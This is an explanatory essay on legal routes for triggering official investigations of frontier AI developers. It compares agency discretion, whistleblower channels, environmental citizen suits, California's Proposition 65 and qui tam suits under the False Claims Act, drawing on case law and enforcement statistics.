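# Who should be able to set off an official investigation of dangerous AI development

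## How official investigations start, and three ways to let more people start them

An official investigation is an inquiry by a public authority that has the legal power to make people answer. The authority may issue a subpoena (an order to testify or hand over records), send inspectors to a site, or demand documents and written reports from a company. An AI company can refuse a journalist's request for its internal safety tests, but if it refuses an agency's subpoena, the agency can go to a judge. Who should be able to start an official investigation is an old question in administrative law. It now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the public can't see much of what matters about their work.

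An older count by the U.S. Department of Justice found that American agencies had about 335 separate authorities to issue administrative subpoenas, which agencies issue themselves and the courts enforce. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations* lists the fairly low requirements for enforcement: the inquiry must fall within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, a 1950 case about the Federal Trade Commission, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency with investigative duties may find out whether a violation is probable before it charges anyone. An agency that wants to investigate a company therefore usually can, and the harder cases are those in which it does not want to or does not know that it should.

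The frontier AI dangers at issue are those that could hurt very many people. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), tracks model capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy. An authority might want to know whether a developer tested for these, what it found, and whether it told the truth about the results. Some failures are illegal in some places, including California and the European Union. But a company could train a model that is good at designing pathogens and guard it badly without violating any statute. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a possible government-led effort to build human-level AI, suggests protecting staff who speak up on a "reasonable belief" that doing so would make a catastrophic incident less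 likely, a test that doesn't depend on whether anyone broke the law.

### Why an authority picks its own targets

The leading American case on an agency's freedom not to act is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners on death row petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), arguing that states were using drugs for lethal injection that the agency had never approved for that purpose. They asked the FDA to require warnings, seize the drugs and recommend prosecutions. The FDA refused because it doubted that it had jurisdiction, and said it would have refused anyway because it generally enforced in this area only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud. The prisoners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against them.

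The majority reasons mostly from agencies' limited resources. An agency cannot act on every technical violation, so it has to judge whether a violation occurred, whether its staff would do more good working on another one, whether it would win, whether the action fits its policies, and whether it has the resources to act at all. The majority thinks judges are poorly placed to decide which violations should come first. It adds that an agency that does nothing coerces nobody, which leaves less for a court to protect. It concludes that courts should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce.

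Congress can override that presumption and require an agency to act on private complaints with a few words in a statute. The majority contrasted the FDA's statute with a labor law under which, once a union member complains about a union election, the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate such complaint" and must sue if the Secretary finds probable cause. Courts could review a refusal under that law. Justice Marshall, who agreed only with the result, thought the presumption was a mistake and would have let courts review refusals, with deference. He also noted that the general statute on agency procedure requires agencies to give reasons when they deny certain written petitions, and that the FDA may have owed the prisoners its explanation. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025) describes a presumptive bar on reviewing non-enforcement that still stands, and severe limits on who may sue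 over government inaction.

This rule seems sensible when the agency knows what is happening in its field. It is weaker otherwise, because the agency cannot rank dangers it has not heard of.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists' standard terms for the two ways of hearing about trouble are "police patrols" and "fire alarms", from McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). The article is about how the US Congress watches agencies, but the distinction also applies to how agencies watch companies. In a police patrol, officials look for problems themselves. *The Bureaucracy*, Magazinnik's lecture summarizing the article, gives the examples of reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing in the field and holding hearings. In a fire alarm system, officials set up ways for citizens and interest groups to watch and call for help. Magazinnik's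 examples include access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms because the work of watching falls to others and legislators spend time only on what their constituents care about.

For AI, a patrol might be a regulator testing every new model. An alarm might be an engineer reporting that the company skipped a test.

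People who raise alarms have interests of their own. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models an informant who tells a legislator that an agency's proposal is better or worse than existing policy. With probability *v* someone else then reveals the truth, and an informant who lied pays a penalty *t*. The expected cost of a lie is *t* × *v*, so a $100,000 penalty with a 2 percent chance of exposure deters only lies worth less than $2,000 to the informant. The legislator can learn from the informant if there is a penalty for lying, if informed people have to do something costly, if the informant probably wants what the legislator wants, or if verification is likely. In general, none of these four conditions is essential, but the legislator learns nothing if all are absent. An anonymous web form comes close to meeting none of them, at least until somebody checks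 the submissions.

### What a tip, a petition and a lawsuit can compel

A tip is information that someone sends to an authority. Officials don't have to act on it or even read it. An informant reward is money that the state pays for information leading to a penalty or recovery. It gives people a reason to send more and better tips, but officials remain just as free to ignore them.

A petition asks the authority to act, and in some cases the law requires the authority to answer. The prisoners in *Heckler* received a refusal with reasons, which they could then challenge in court. The least formal kind is a letter petition, an ordinary letter that a court or agency may treat as a formal request to act. The writer doesn't need a lawyer or have to follow the filing rules, but the court or agency has considerable discretion over whether to treat the letter as a formal request.

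A lawsuit is the only one of these that someone other than the investigating authority must deal with, because a court has to rule on it, even if only to dismiss it. If the case isn't dismissed, the person suing can usually demand relevant records from the other side, a power close to an agency's subpoena. The barrier is standing, the legal right to bring a particular case, which the law usually reserves for people who have suffered harm. Relaxed standing lets people sue in the public interest with little or no personal harm. A qui tam suit combines a lawsuit with a reward by letting a private person sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered.

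These routes do not work equally well for dangers that break no law. A reward depends on a penalty or a recovery, and a lawsuit needs a legal claim, but a petition can at least ask an agency to investigate a subject within its authority. Much also depends on what legislators write into the law. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) advises drafters of AI rules to state who can invoke each duty, and warns that an order can set up oversight while leaving the complaint route to a later instrument. Even a detailed statute may provide some routes but not others. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets citizens file complaints but, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, gives them no private right to sue.

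### Insiders and outsiders

An insider works or worked for the developer or its contractors. An outsider has only public information, or what reached them as a victim, user or researcher. Insiders know more and have more to lose. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined thirty whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least 90 percent were employees of the organization they reported, between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. The sample came from lists of notable cases, which leave out people whom nobody listened to, so it probably overstates the insiders' share. The paper also cites a lower share, 62 percent, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets.

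Older evidence suggests that outsiders play a larger part in exposing corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that employees revealed 19 percent of the frauds they studied, industry regulators 16 percent, the media and auditors 14 percent each, and the SEC only 6 percent. AI investigations may well depend on insiders more than these figures suggest, because fraud tends to leave traces in published accounts, where a skeptical analyst can find them, while a worrying test result from an unreleased model leaves none.

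Some people are not clearly insiders or outsiders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees could strengthen accountability, though developers would also have to run more reporting channels. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses outside evaluators who work within a developer. They would have much of an insider's access, and both the developer and their own employer could punish them. The paper proposes that they be free to report serious safety risks to authorities without retaliation from either organization.

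### How to judge a channel

Three measures help in comparing these arrangements. The first is detection gain, meaning wrongdoing or danger that someone found, or found sooner, because a channel existed. It is hard to measure because even when a tip led to a penalty, officials might have learned the same thing a month later without it. In one of the better comparisons, Dyck and colleagues found that for frauds against the government, where informants could earn money, the incentive affected detection and did not increase frivolous suits.

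A frivolous claim has no serious basis in fact or law, which makes it different from an honest claim that turns out to be wrong. For example, an engineer might report a missing safety test without knowing that another team ran it. A good reporting channel has to allow for such mistakes, because rules harsh enough to punish her would also deter colleagues who were right from reporting.

A channel is captured when it is controlled by groups it was not meant to serve, such as regulated firms, competitors, or repeat claimants and their lawyers. This can happen even if every report is accurate. For example, a developer could steer the authority's attention away from itself by reporting only its rivals' breaches.

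All of these bear on screening, which is how an authority sorts reports before investigators examine them. Suppose an authority receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 1 percent are true. A fairly good screen might pass 80 percent of the true reports and 5 percent of the false ones. Investigators would then see 80 true reports and 495 false ones, so only about 14 percent of the reports reaching them would be true.

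The result swings widely with the share of true reports at the start:

| True reports among the 10,000 | True reports passed | False reports passed | Sound share of what investigators see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |

In general, if *p* is the share of all reports that are true, *s* the pass rate for true reports and *f* the pass rate for the rest, the share of passing reports that are true is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Passing this screen multiplies the odds that a report is true by *s*/*f*, which is 0.80/0.05 = 16, so odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99.

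The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) does the same arithmetic for lie detectors, using a hypothetical test that is fairly accurate. If 10,000 criminal suspects take the test and 5,000 are guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who fail are guilty. If 10,000 security employees take it and 10 are spies, only 0.5 to 5 percent of those who fail are spies. The Council concluded that the base rate, meaning the share of people tested who are guilty, matters far more than the accuracy of the test or the strictness of the pass mark.

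A flood of bad reports lowers that share even when the number of true ones stays the same. Adding 10,000 baseless reports to the example lowers the sound share of what investigators see from 14 to about 7 percent. Floods of this size do happen. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

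Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters little for compliance, as long as few of them succeed. They are right about companies' incentives, because a firm that expects a fine whether or not it obeys has less reason to obey. But they leave out the time investigators spend on false tips, a problem they raise elsewhere in the paper, where they cite an estimate of 30 to 50 SEC staff for tens of thousands of tips a year.

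The best screen also depends on the number of investigators. Suppose each investigator in the original example can work through 25 reports a year. Clearing all 575 in a year takes 23 investigators, who will come across all 80 true reports that passed the screen. Ten investigators picking reports at random get through 250 and come across about 35 true ones. A stricter screen that passes half of the true reports and 1 percent of the false ones sends on 50 true and 99 false reports, which six investigators can clear. An authority with fewer than fifteen investigators would find more real danger with the stricter screen, even though it rejects 50 of the 100 true reports before anyone investigates them.

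## Citizen suits under US environmental law

A citizen suit is a lawsuit in which a private person or group enforces a public regulation against a violator, or against an agency that neglects a duty. The US Congress authorized such suits in the Clean Air Act of 1970 and in nearly every other federal pollution law of that decade. They help make up for a shortage of investigators, since a river conservation group with a lawyer can bring a case that the agency lacks the staff to pursue.

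Legislators' concerns about enforcement went beyond staffing. *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top* (Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, 2021) quotes Senator Edmund Muskie's doubt that even a well-staffed, well-meaning agency could monitor every potential violation. Senator Philip Hart blamed a lack of will. At a 1971 hearing cited in *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement* (Gardner, 2025), he said that federal authorities already had forceful court remedies against the pollution of Lake Superior, while the people who cared most about the lake had none.

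### How a Clean Water Act suit works

The Clean Water Act of 1972 forbids factories and sewage plants from discharging pollutants into US waters without a permit. *The Diminished Need for Citizen Suits to Enforce the Clean Water Act* explains that permit holders must collect and report data. The discharge reports are public. If a permit allows 10 micrograms of a metal per liter and the factory's March report shows 14, anyone who reads the report has most of a legal case, because a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the factory was careless or that the metal killed any fish.

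Before suing, the plaintiff must send a letter giving 60 days' notice to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the state and the alleged violator, under the statute published by GovInfo. The letter must be specific enough for them to identify the limit at issue and the violation. The alleged violator can use the 60 days to comply, and the government can use them to bring its own case. If the government has gone to court and is "diligently prosecuting" the violation, citizens can't start a separate suit, but they may join the government's case if it is in federal court. According to Law360's *Enforcement Doesn't Bar All CWA Citizen Suits, 1st Circ. Says*, the full First Circuit, a federal appeals court in New England, held that government enforcement does not bar all private suits.

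A company can try to abuse the bar on citizen suits by getting a friendly agency to sue it first. In 1992 Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, gave notice that it would sue Laidlaw, which ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina. Laidlaw's lawyer asked the state to sue the company, drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The state and Laidlaw settled for $100,000 on the last day before the notice period ran out. The statute blocks a citizen suit only if the government is prosecuting diligently, and a federal judge later ruled that the state had not done so and let the citizen suit continue.

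A plaintiff who wins can get an order to stop the violation. The court can also impose penalties, but these go to the US Treasury. Gardner recounts that supporters of the law had proposed qui tam rewards and that Congress left them out. Winners can recover reasonable legal and expert costs, and PolicyRisk's *Title 33, §1365* notes that a party that mostly wins can too. It also notes that the Attorney General and the EPA get 45 days to review a proposed settlement before a court may enter it as a judgment.

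### Standing in federal court

The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only actual cases and controversies, and the Supreme Court treats this as a limit on standing that Congress cannot simply remove. The modern test, from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), requires a plaintiff to show an injury in fact, a causal connection between the injury and the conduct at issue, and a likelihood that a favorable decision would remedy it. Defenders of Wildlife had challenged a rule that excused US agencies from checking whether projects they funded abroad would harm endangered species. Two of its members had visited the affected habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and said they meant to return, without saying when. The Court held that such "some day" intentions were too vague to show an injury. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue, but the Court held that Congress could not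 turn the public's general interest in lawful government into a personal injury.

Justice Kennedy, concurring, conceded that it might seem trivial to require the two to buy airline tickets. Gardner mentions that large groups have since created standing in a similar way, for example by buying a ticket to visit the Everglades. Small local groups find this harder to do.

*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the South Carolina case, was more favorable to plaintiffs. The incinerator had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times, but the trial judge found no proven harm to the river. The Supreme Court held that plaintiffs had to show injury to themselves, not to the river. Neighbors who had stopped swimming and fishing there because they reasonably feared the mercury met that test, and penalties paid to the Treasury would help them by discouraging further violations. The dissent objected that such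 plaintiffs act as a "self-appointed mini-EPA".

The Court became stricter again in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The 1,853 people whose reports it had sent to businesses could sue for damages over the false label. The other 6,332 could not, because the label had stayed in the bureau's files and a risk that never came about did not entitle them to money. The Court said that someone exposed to a risk of future harm may still seek an order to prevent it if the risk is sufficiently imminent and substantial. A suit to stop a dangerous AI training run would have to rely on this rule.

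### Whether a future catastrophe counts as an injury

Federal courts have already heard a claim that a new technology might destroy the world. In 2008 two private individuals, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. The defendants were several US agencies and CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider (*Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008). Sancho and Wagner lost, and Wagner appealed. The Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal in a three-page decision, *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). The court required a "credible threat of harm" and found only a speculative fear. It added that the US government did not control the collider, so the government would neither cause the feared "destruction of the earth" nor be able to prevent it, and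 that CERN had not been properly served with the lawsuit.

A suit against an American AI developer would avoid the last two problems, because the developer controls its own training runs and a US court can order it to stop one. Injury would be much harder to prove. Judges mostly consider how likely and how near a harm is, rather than multiplying its probability by its size as an economist would. *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a surveillance case, required the injury to be "certainly impending", though a footnote allowed that a substantial risk had sometimes been enough. The Ninth Circuit (2026) relied on *Clapper* in ruling against three local governments that expected to lose tax revenue from uranium mines, because the companies hadn't opened the mines yet and a future injury must be "imminent," not "speculative."

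Recent climate plaintiffs have done no better, despite having far more scientific evidence. *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Adler, 2026) describes a suit by young people who argued that giving less weight to future climate damage discriminates against them and later generations. The court found that they met none of the three requirements. *Lighthiser v. Trump* (Environmental Law Reporter, 2026) covers another youth suit, in which 22 plaintiffs challenged three executive orders and lost in the same court that June.

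An older precedent helps plaintiffs who face a small risk. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a case about a pesticide that thins the ozone layer, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted a lifetime skin cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000 as grounds to sue. The Council had some 490,000 members, so two to four of them would probably develop skin cancer.

That reasoning works only if the members' risks are independent. At 1 in 200,000 each, the expected number of cases among the members is 2.45, and the chance of at least one case is about 91 percent. An AI catastrophe that had the same probability and killed everybody would also give an expected 2.45 deaths among the members, but the chance that any of them is harmed would still be 1 in 200,000. In 2007 the same court said that plaintiffs must show a substantial probability of harm as well as a substantial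 increase in risk, so the 2006 case is a weak basis for an AI suit.

Plaintiffs would probably have a better chance suing over a smaller, more immediate harm. If hackers used a model to help them attack a hospital, the hospital could sue over the model's safeguards, and the documents it obtained through the lawsuit might reveal something worse. A claim about catastrophe would need strong evidence that the risk was substantial, and the best evidence may well be the developer's unpublished tests.

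### Whether private suits add to public enforcement

Citizens bring few of these suits. Using Justice Department records for 2001 to 2016, Adelman and Reilly-Diakun count 170 Clean Water Act suits against private entities, compared with about 10,500 state and federal enforcement actions. Roughly 19,000 facilities hold permits, so there was about one suit for every 110 facilities over the sixteen years. Gardner thinks the Justice Department's records omit many suits. He matched notice letters received by the EPA with federal court records and found 2,907 notices and 1,108 resulting lawsuits for roughly the middle ten years of that period. His count includes suits against cities and other public bodies, which explains some of the gap. Even so, it averages about 110 suits a year, around a sixth of the yearly number of government actions.

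The number of citizen suits doesn't show what they detected. Some of the most direct evidence comes from a 1984 Environmental Law Institute study, which Adelman and Reilly-Diakun quote. It reports that, according to officials, a large portion of notices concerned violations that the EPA had missed or that deserved action although they weren't on its priority list.

Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, tried to measure how regulators respond to citizen suits. Private groups and regulators both tend to pursue the worst polluters, so the two kinds of enforcement would rise together even if neither influenced the other. To isolate the effect of the suits, Langpap and Shimshack used "judicial instruments", meaning differences in the courts that affect how attractive it is to sue but should not otherwise affect how regulators treat a facility. They found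 that citizen suits caused regulators to monitor more and punish significantly less.

More monitoring improves detection. Whether less punishment matters depends on what the private suits replace it with, and a polluter who pays a private group's lawyers and cleans up may have been deterred enough. *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits* (Langpap, 2007) offers a model that fits this result, in which a regulator with limited power uses all of it when citizen suits threaten only small penalties, and relies more on citizens as the expected penalty rises. The 2010 study calls for caution because it examined only 54 cases, all against publicly owned sewage works. Its method also assumes that a court's leanings don't affect the regulator's own decisions, which is a strong assumption for sanctions, since regulators may end up before the same judges.

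Later work gives mixed evidence on whether citizens act where regulators do not. In Gardner's data, areas with many environmental groups see more notices where the EPA has found few violations, which suggests that groups fill some gaps in enforcement. But sending a notice takes little effort, and experienced groups are much more likely to follow one with a lawsuit where the EPA is already imposing heavy penalties. Gardner suspects that some of them use the agency's findings to build their own cases. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun find no association between the number of suits in a state and how rigorously that state enforces the law. The suits cluster where environmental groups are numerous and in the western states of the Ninth Circuit, whose judges have a reputation for favoring environmental plaintiffs. The Carolinas, Indiana and Louisiana have some of the highest discharges but relatively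 few suits.

Most of the environmental suits in the Justice Department's records target the government, and only 18 percent are enforcement actions against private entities. Suits against the government may matter more when an agency is unwilling to act. Adelman and Glicksman (2020), in *Reevaluating Citizen Suits in Theory and Practice*, conclude that citizen suits constrain agencies most usefully when an administration's ideology conflicts with the law it is supposed to carry out.

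Ordinary complaints can uncover many violations at less expense than lawsuits if the agency acts on them. *Citizen complaints can be a useful early warning system for governments* (Colmer, Evans and Shimshack, 2023) examines pollution complaints about more than 23,000 Texas facilities from 2003 to 2019. In a typical month, fewer than 3 percent of facilities were investigated. A complaint raised the chance of an investigation by nearly 75 percentage points over the following two months, and the resulting investigations were two to four times as likely as others to find violations. Complainants needed neither a lawyer nor standing, but they depended entirely on the agency to act. The Daily Climate's *Texas lawmakers raised pollution fines for the first time* reports that the legislature has since made it easier for the state regulator to ignore citizen complaints, a change it could not have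 made for federal lawsuits.

### Repeat plaintiffs and settlement money

A few groups bring many of the cases. In Gardner's data, more than a third of notices came from groups that sent at least 50 in ten years. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun found that one organization filed 40 percent of California's suits against private parties and that two filed 75 percent of Washington's. They don't see this as a "cartel", because there are so few cases that even a moderately active group will account for a large share. They also found that courts awarded environmental groups legal fees in only 17 percent of their cases, too rarely for fees to explain where people sue.

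Much of the money may not appear in court awards, however, because many cases settle. National Law Review's *A Cottage Industry* (2026), written for owners of industrial facilities, who are potential defendants, describes a California settlement of about $325,000. The plaintiffs' lawyers received $185,500 in fees and costs, an environmental fund received $100,000, and the plaintiff group received $40,000 for monitoring compliance. The article also reports that a foundation which often receives such payments has made large grants to groups that bring the suits. That is legal and may be good for rivers, but it restores some of the reward that Congress declined to offer. The article doesn't show that this settlement is typical. According to the article, the public record is thin because many defendants settle confidentially before anyone files a complaint.

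There is little sign that citizen suits have led to large numbers of frivolous claims. Plaintiffs won roughly half of the lawsuits in Gardner's data. One-time plaintiffs won about 70 percent of the time and large groups about 50 percent, perhaps because the groups are more willing to test new legal arguments. However, Gardner counts every settlement as a win, and a company may settle a bad claim because fighting it would cost more.

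### California's Proposition 65

California offers outsiders a larger reward and a lower barrier. Proposition 65, which the state's voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before knowingly exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. According to the California Assembly's *AB 2577* (2026), an analysis of a reform bill, the state Attorney General and local prosecutors can enforce the law. So can any person acting in the public interest who gives 60 days' notice, provided that no prosecutor has taken up the violation. The private enforcer needn't have bought the product or suffered any harm. State courts can allow this because the constitutional test in *Lujan* binds only federal courts.

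Penalties can reach $2,500 per violation per day, plus attorney's fees. A private enforcer keeps a quarter of the penalty and the state gets the rest. *December 2025 Bounty Hunter Plaintiff Claims*, by Keller and Heckman, a law firm that writes for manufacturers, credits these terms with creating a group of plaintiffs' lawyers who specialize in the statute.

Proposition 65 produces far more cases than the Clean Water Act. Bureau Veritas, a product-testing company, publishes quarterly counts of metals cases and their share of all settlements and judgments, from which a total can be estimated. Its *Enforcement Trends* lists 199 metals cases, or 61 percent, for the first quarter of 2025, which implies a total of about 325. The July bulletin, *CA Proposition 65* (2025), implies about 420 for the second quarter, and the October bulletin implies between 440 and 490 for the third. That makes around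 1,200 settlements and judgments in nine months. Lead was the chemical most often at issue, and food and dietary supplements were the leading product category in the second and third quarters. A single case can also cover many companies. In *Center for Environmental Health v. Aesop USA, Inc*, a nonprofit sent notices to the Attorney General and the district attorney of every California county, then proposed one consent judgment for a list of defendants.

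Since 2002, California has tried to screen these claims by requiring a certificate of merit. The private enforcer must state that someone with relevant expertise has reviewed the facts and that the case is reasonable and meritorious, and must send the Attorney General the supporting information. A later amendment requires the Attorney General to tell the parties if he thinks the claim has no merit. Nobody can count the baseless notices that the certificate has discouraged, but it hasn't kept the number of cases low, partly because the requirement is easy to meet. A laboratory report showing lead in a jar of spice may be enough to start a case, because the business must prove that the exposure is too small to need a warning. The claim isn't frivolous under that rule, even if the warning would protect hardly anybody.

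The certificate also does not affect how a case ends. According to the Assembly analysis, some settlements have produced neither a warning nor a reduction in exposure. In a 2024 case about canned fish, the court approved a settlement despite the Attorney General's objection that it allowed mercury exposure to rise without a warning. In a 2012 case, the court approved a settlement whose warnings about benzene from propane tanks would never have reached consumers. A judge in 2014 wrote that the lawyers' fees "appear to be excessive" but then accepted them. Judges have only been able to accept or reject a settlement as a whole, so a judge who objects to the fees also has to hold up the warnings, as happened in a 2024 case against Amazon. Under the 2026 bill, which the Attorney General sponsored, judges would approve the rest of a settlement while the parties argue over fees. The bill would also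 require the judge to find a public benefit and, in cases about missing warnings, require the settlement to provide a warning or reduce exposure. Three Assembly committees passed it with no votes against.

High fees alone don't prove abuse, because small cases cost a lot to bring, whoever brings them. When the California Attorney General settled a case about cadmium and lead in seafood, one company paid $30,000 in penalties and $35,000 in fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California AG Resolves Litigation Alleging Elevated Levels of Cadmium and Lead* (2026). The worry about private enforcers is that they choose cases for the fees. The Attorney General's *Annual Settlement Reports* help by summarizing each year's private settlements by enforcer, so anyone can see who uses the law most.

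The National Law Review reports that in 2025 a federal court also barred the Attorney General and all private enforcers from using the law to require warnings about acrylamide in food, because the science was too disputed to make businesses give them. The Attorney General appealed. A law requiring AI developers to warn the public about contested dangers might face the same objection.

### Evidence that outsiders could get

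Outsiders can use both the Clean Water Act and California's Proposition 65 because they can get the evidence without anyone's permission. Coplan's *Citizen Litigants Citizen Regulators* lists ease of proof and permit holders' own monitoring and reporting among the factors that favor Clean Water Act suits. In California, groups look up industrial sites in a public stormwater database and send notices based on a template. A Proposition 65 enforcer can buy the product and send it to a laboratory. The Clean Water Act also makes it a crime to knowingly falsify a discharge report, so companies can't safely protect themselves by inventing better numbers.

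Published data alone is not enough to produce citizen suits. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require more monitoring and to allow some penalties to pay for projects to address pollution, but Gardner notes that citizen suits under the law did not noticeably increase. Someone still needs the money and the motive to sue. A fixed limit also helps a great deal, because a plaintiff can then prove a violation by comparing the published figure with the limit.

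A frontier AI developer might publish a fifty-page safety policy that gives outsiders very little to sue over. The closest equivalent to a discharge permit would be a duty to run specified tests, publish the results and stay below a stated limit. Such a limit is harder to write for a model's help with biological weapons than for mercury in a river. Some results would be too dangerous to publish because an attacker could learn from them which model to use and what to ask it. Those results would have to go to the regulator alone, which would leave outsiders no better placed to sue over them than Lake Superior's neighbors were in 1971.

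## The US False Claims Act, which lets informants sue for the government

An insider can know about wrongdoing that a company never discloses. The False Claims Act, which President Lincoln signed in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army, pays people to sue over it. The act applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money or knowingly avoids paying money they owe the government. A hospital violates it by billing Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, for scans it never performed. A nurse who notices can sue on the government's behalf, in what is called a qui tam suit, and keep part of the money recovered.

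The person who brings the suit, called a relator, need not have lost anything herself. Plaintiffs in federal court must show an injury, and the Supreme Court held in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000) that a relator can rely on the government's injury from the fraud. The Act in effect assigns her part of the government's claim, much as a creditor can sell a debt to someone who then sues to collect it.

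### From the sealed complaint to the judgment

The relator files her complaint under seal, so neither the public nor the accused company knows about it. She delivers it to the government with a written account of substantially all the important evidence she has. As Willett (2026) explains in *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, an opinion for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the government then has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to join the suit. A judge can extend this period for good cause, and extensions often add up to years.

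If the Justice Department joins, it takes primary responsibility for the case and the relator plays a secondary part. If it declines, she may continue alone, though the Department can join later if it shows good cause. The seal eventually comes off either way, so the Act, unlike the SEC's program of cash awards for tips, can't guarantee anonymity.

A company that loses pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The penalties can exceed the damages when the claims are small and numerous. In a suit over the marketing of HIV drugs by Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company, a jury found 159,574 false claims. The judge tripled the government's $120 million loss to $360 million and added $8,000 for each claim, about $1.28 billion more, bringing the total to nearly fourteen times the loss, according to Bloomberg Government's *Janssen Liability Increased to $1.6 Billion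 in Drug Fraud Suit* (2025).

The relator gets a larger share of the recovery if she pursues the case without the Department. *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) reports that she can receive 15 to 25 percent if the Department joined and 25 to 30 percent if it declined. If a clinic overbilled Medicare by $1 million and had to pay $3 million, leaving penalties aside, the relator would get $450,000 to $750,000 in a joined case and $750,000 to $900,000 in a declined one. Someone who took part in the fraud can also collect, but a court can reduce her share if she planned and initiated it, and she gets nothing if she is criminally convicted for her role.

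Under the first-to-file bar, once an informant has sued, only the government can bring a related suit based on the same facts while the first is pending. An accountant who waits a year to gather more evidence may find that a colleague has filed first. The rule encourages early reporting and prevents employees from filing separate suits over the same fraud, but it can also favor a thin complaint over a more careful one filed a week later.

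The public-disclosure bar generally requires a court to dismiss a suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in the news media, a federal report or certain federal hearings. The suit can survive if the government opposes dismissal or if the relator is an "original source", roughly someone who told the government before the disclosure or who has independent knowledge that materially adds to it. Under the Clean Water Act, by contrast, a plaintiff can build a case from a factory's public reports. The False Claims Act pays relators for new information, which insiders usually have more of.

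### The government's power to end a suit

The government can ask a court to dismiss an informant's suit over her objection, provided she gets notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For decades the Justice Department seldom did so. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2023, in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources*, that the government can seek dismissal even in a case it originally declined to join, as long as it joins the case first.

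The Fifth Circuit applied that ruling in November 2026 to a suit about the safety of a clinical trial. Brook Jackson had worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a contractor running three sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She repeatedly told her supervisors about departures from the trial's rules and recommended pausing enrollment. She then reported her concerns to the FDA, and Ventavia fired her the same day, saying she was not a "good fit". Jackson sued in January 2021. The government declined to join the suit and later asked the court to dismiss it. It argued that her claims lacked merit, that they conflicted with public health policy, and that the litigation would burden the FDA and other agencies with demands for documents. The trial court dismissed the case, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal.

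The dismissal power strongly protects against frivolous suits and can spare officials years of work on a case they think is wrong. But the government's second and third reasons could apply equally to a true claim. An administration that had publicly endorsed a company's product could use them to end a suit that embarrassed both. A judge would hold a hearing, but *Polansky* gives the government wide discretion to dismiss. A qui tam suit therefore offers someone reporting danger only limited protection against an unwilling government.

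Jackson also lost her claim that Ventavia had illegally retaliated against her. The Act protects employees who try to stop fraud on the government that violates the Act, and reporting that a clinical trial is unsafe doesn't necessarily count. The trial court concluded that she hadn't adequately alleged that she had tried to stop such violations or that Ventavia knew she had.

### Suits and recoveries in 2025

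Relators filed 31 suits in fiscal year 1987, just after Congress strengthened the Act's incentives. They filed a record 1,297 in fiscal 2025, which ended that September, while the government opened 401 matters of its own. The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* also separate the money from qui tam suits that the government joined or otherwise pursued from the money in suits it declined:

| Fiscal year | Qui tam suits filed | Settlements and judgments, government joined | Settlements and judgments, government declined |
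|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 598 | $1.21 billion | $0.48 billion |
| 2022 | 660 | $0.81 billion | $1.20 billion |
| 2023 | 712 | $2.03 billion | $0.50 billion |
| 2024 | 980 | $2.32 billion | $0.31 billion |
| 2025 | 1,297 | $3.05 billion | $2.29 billion |
| All years since October 1986 | 18,253 | $53.11 billion | $7.86 billion |

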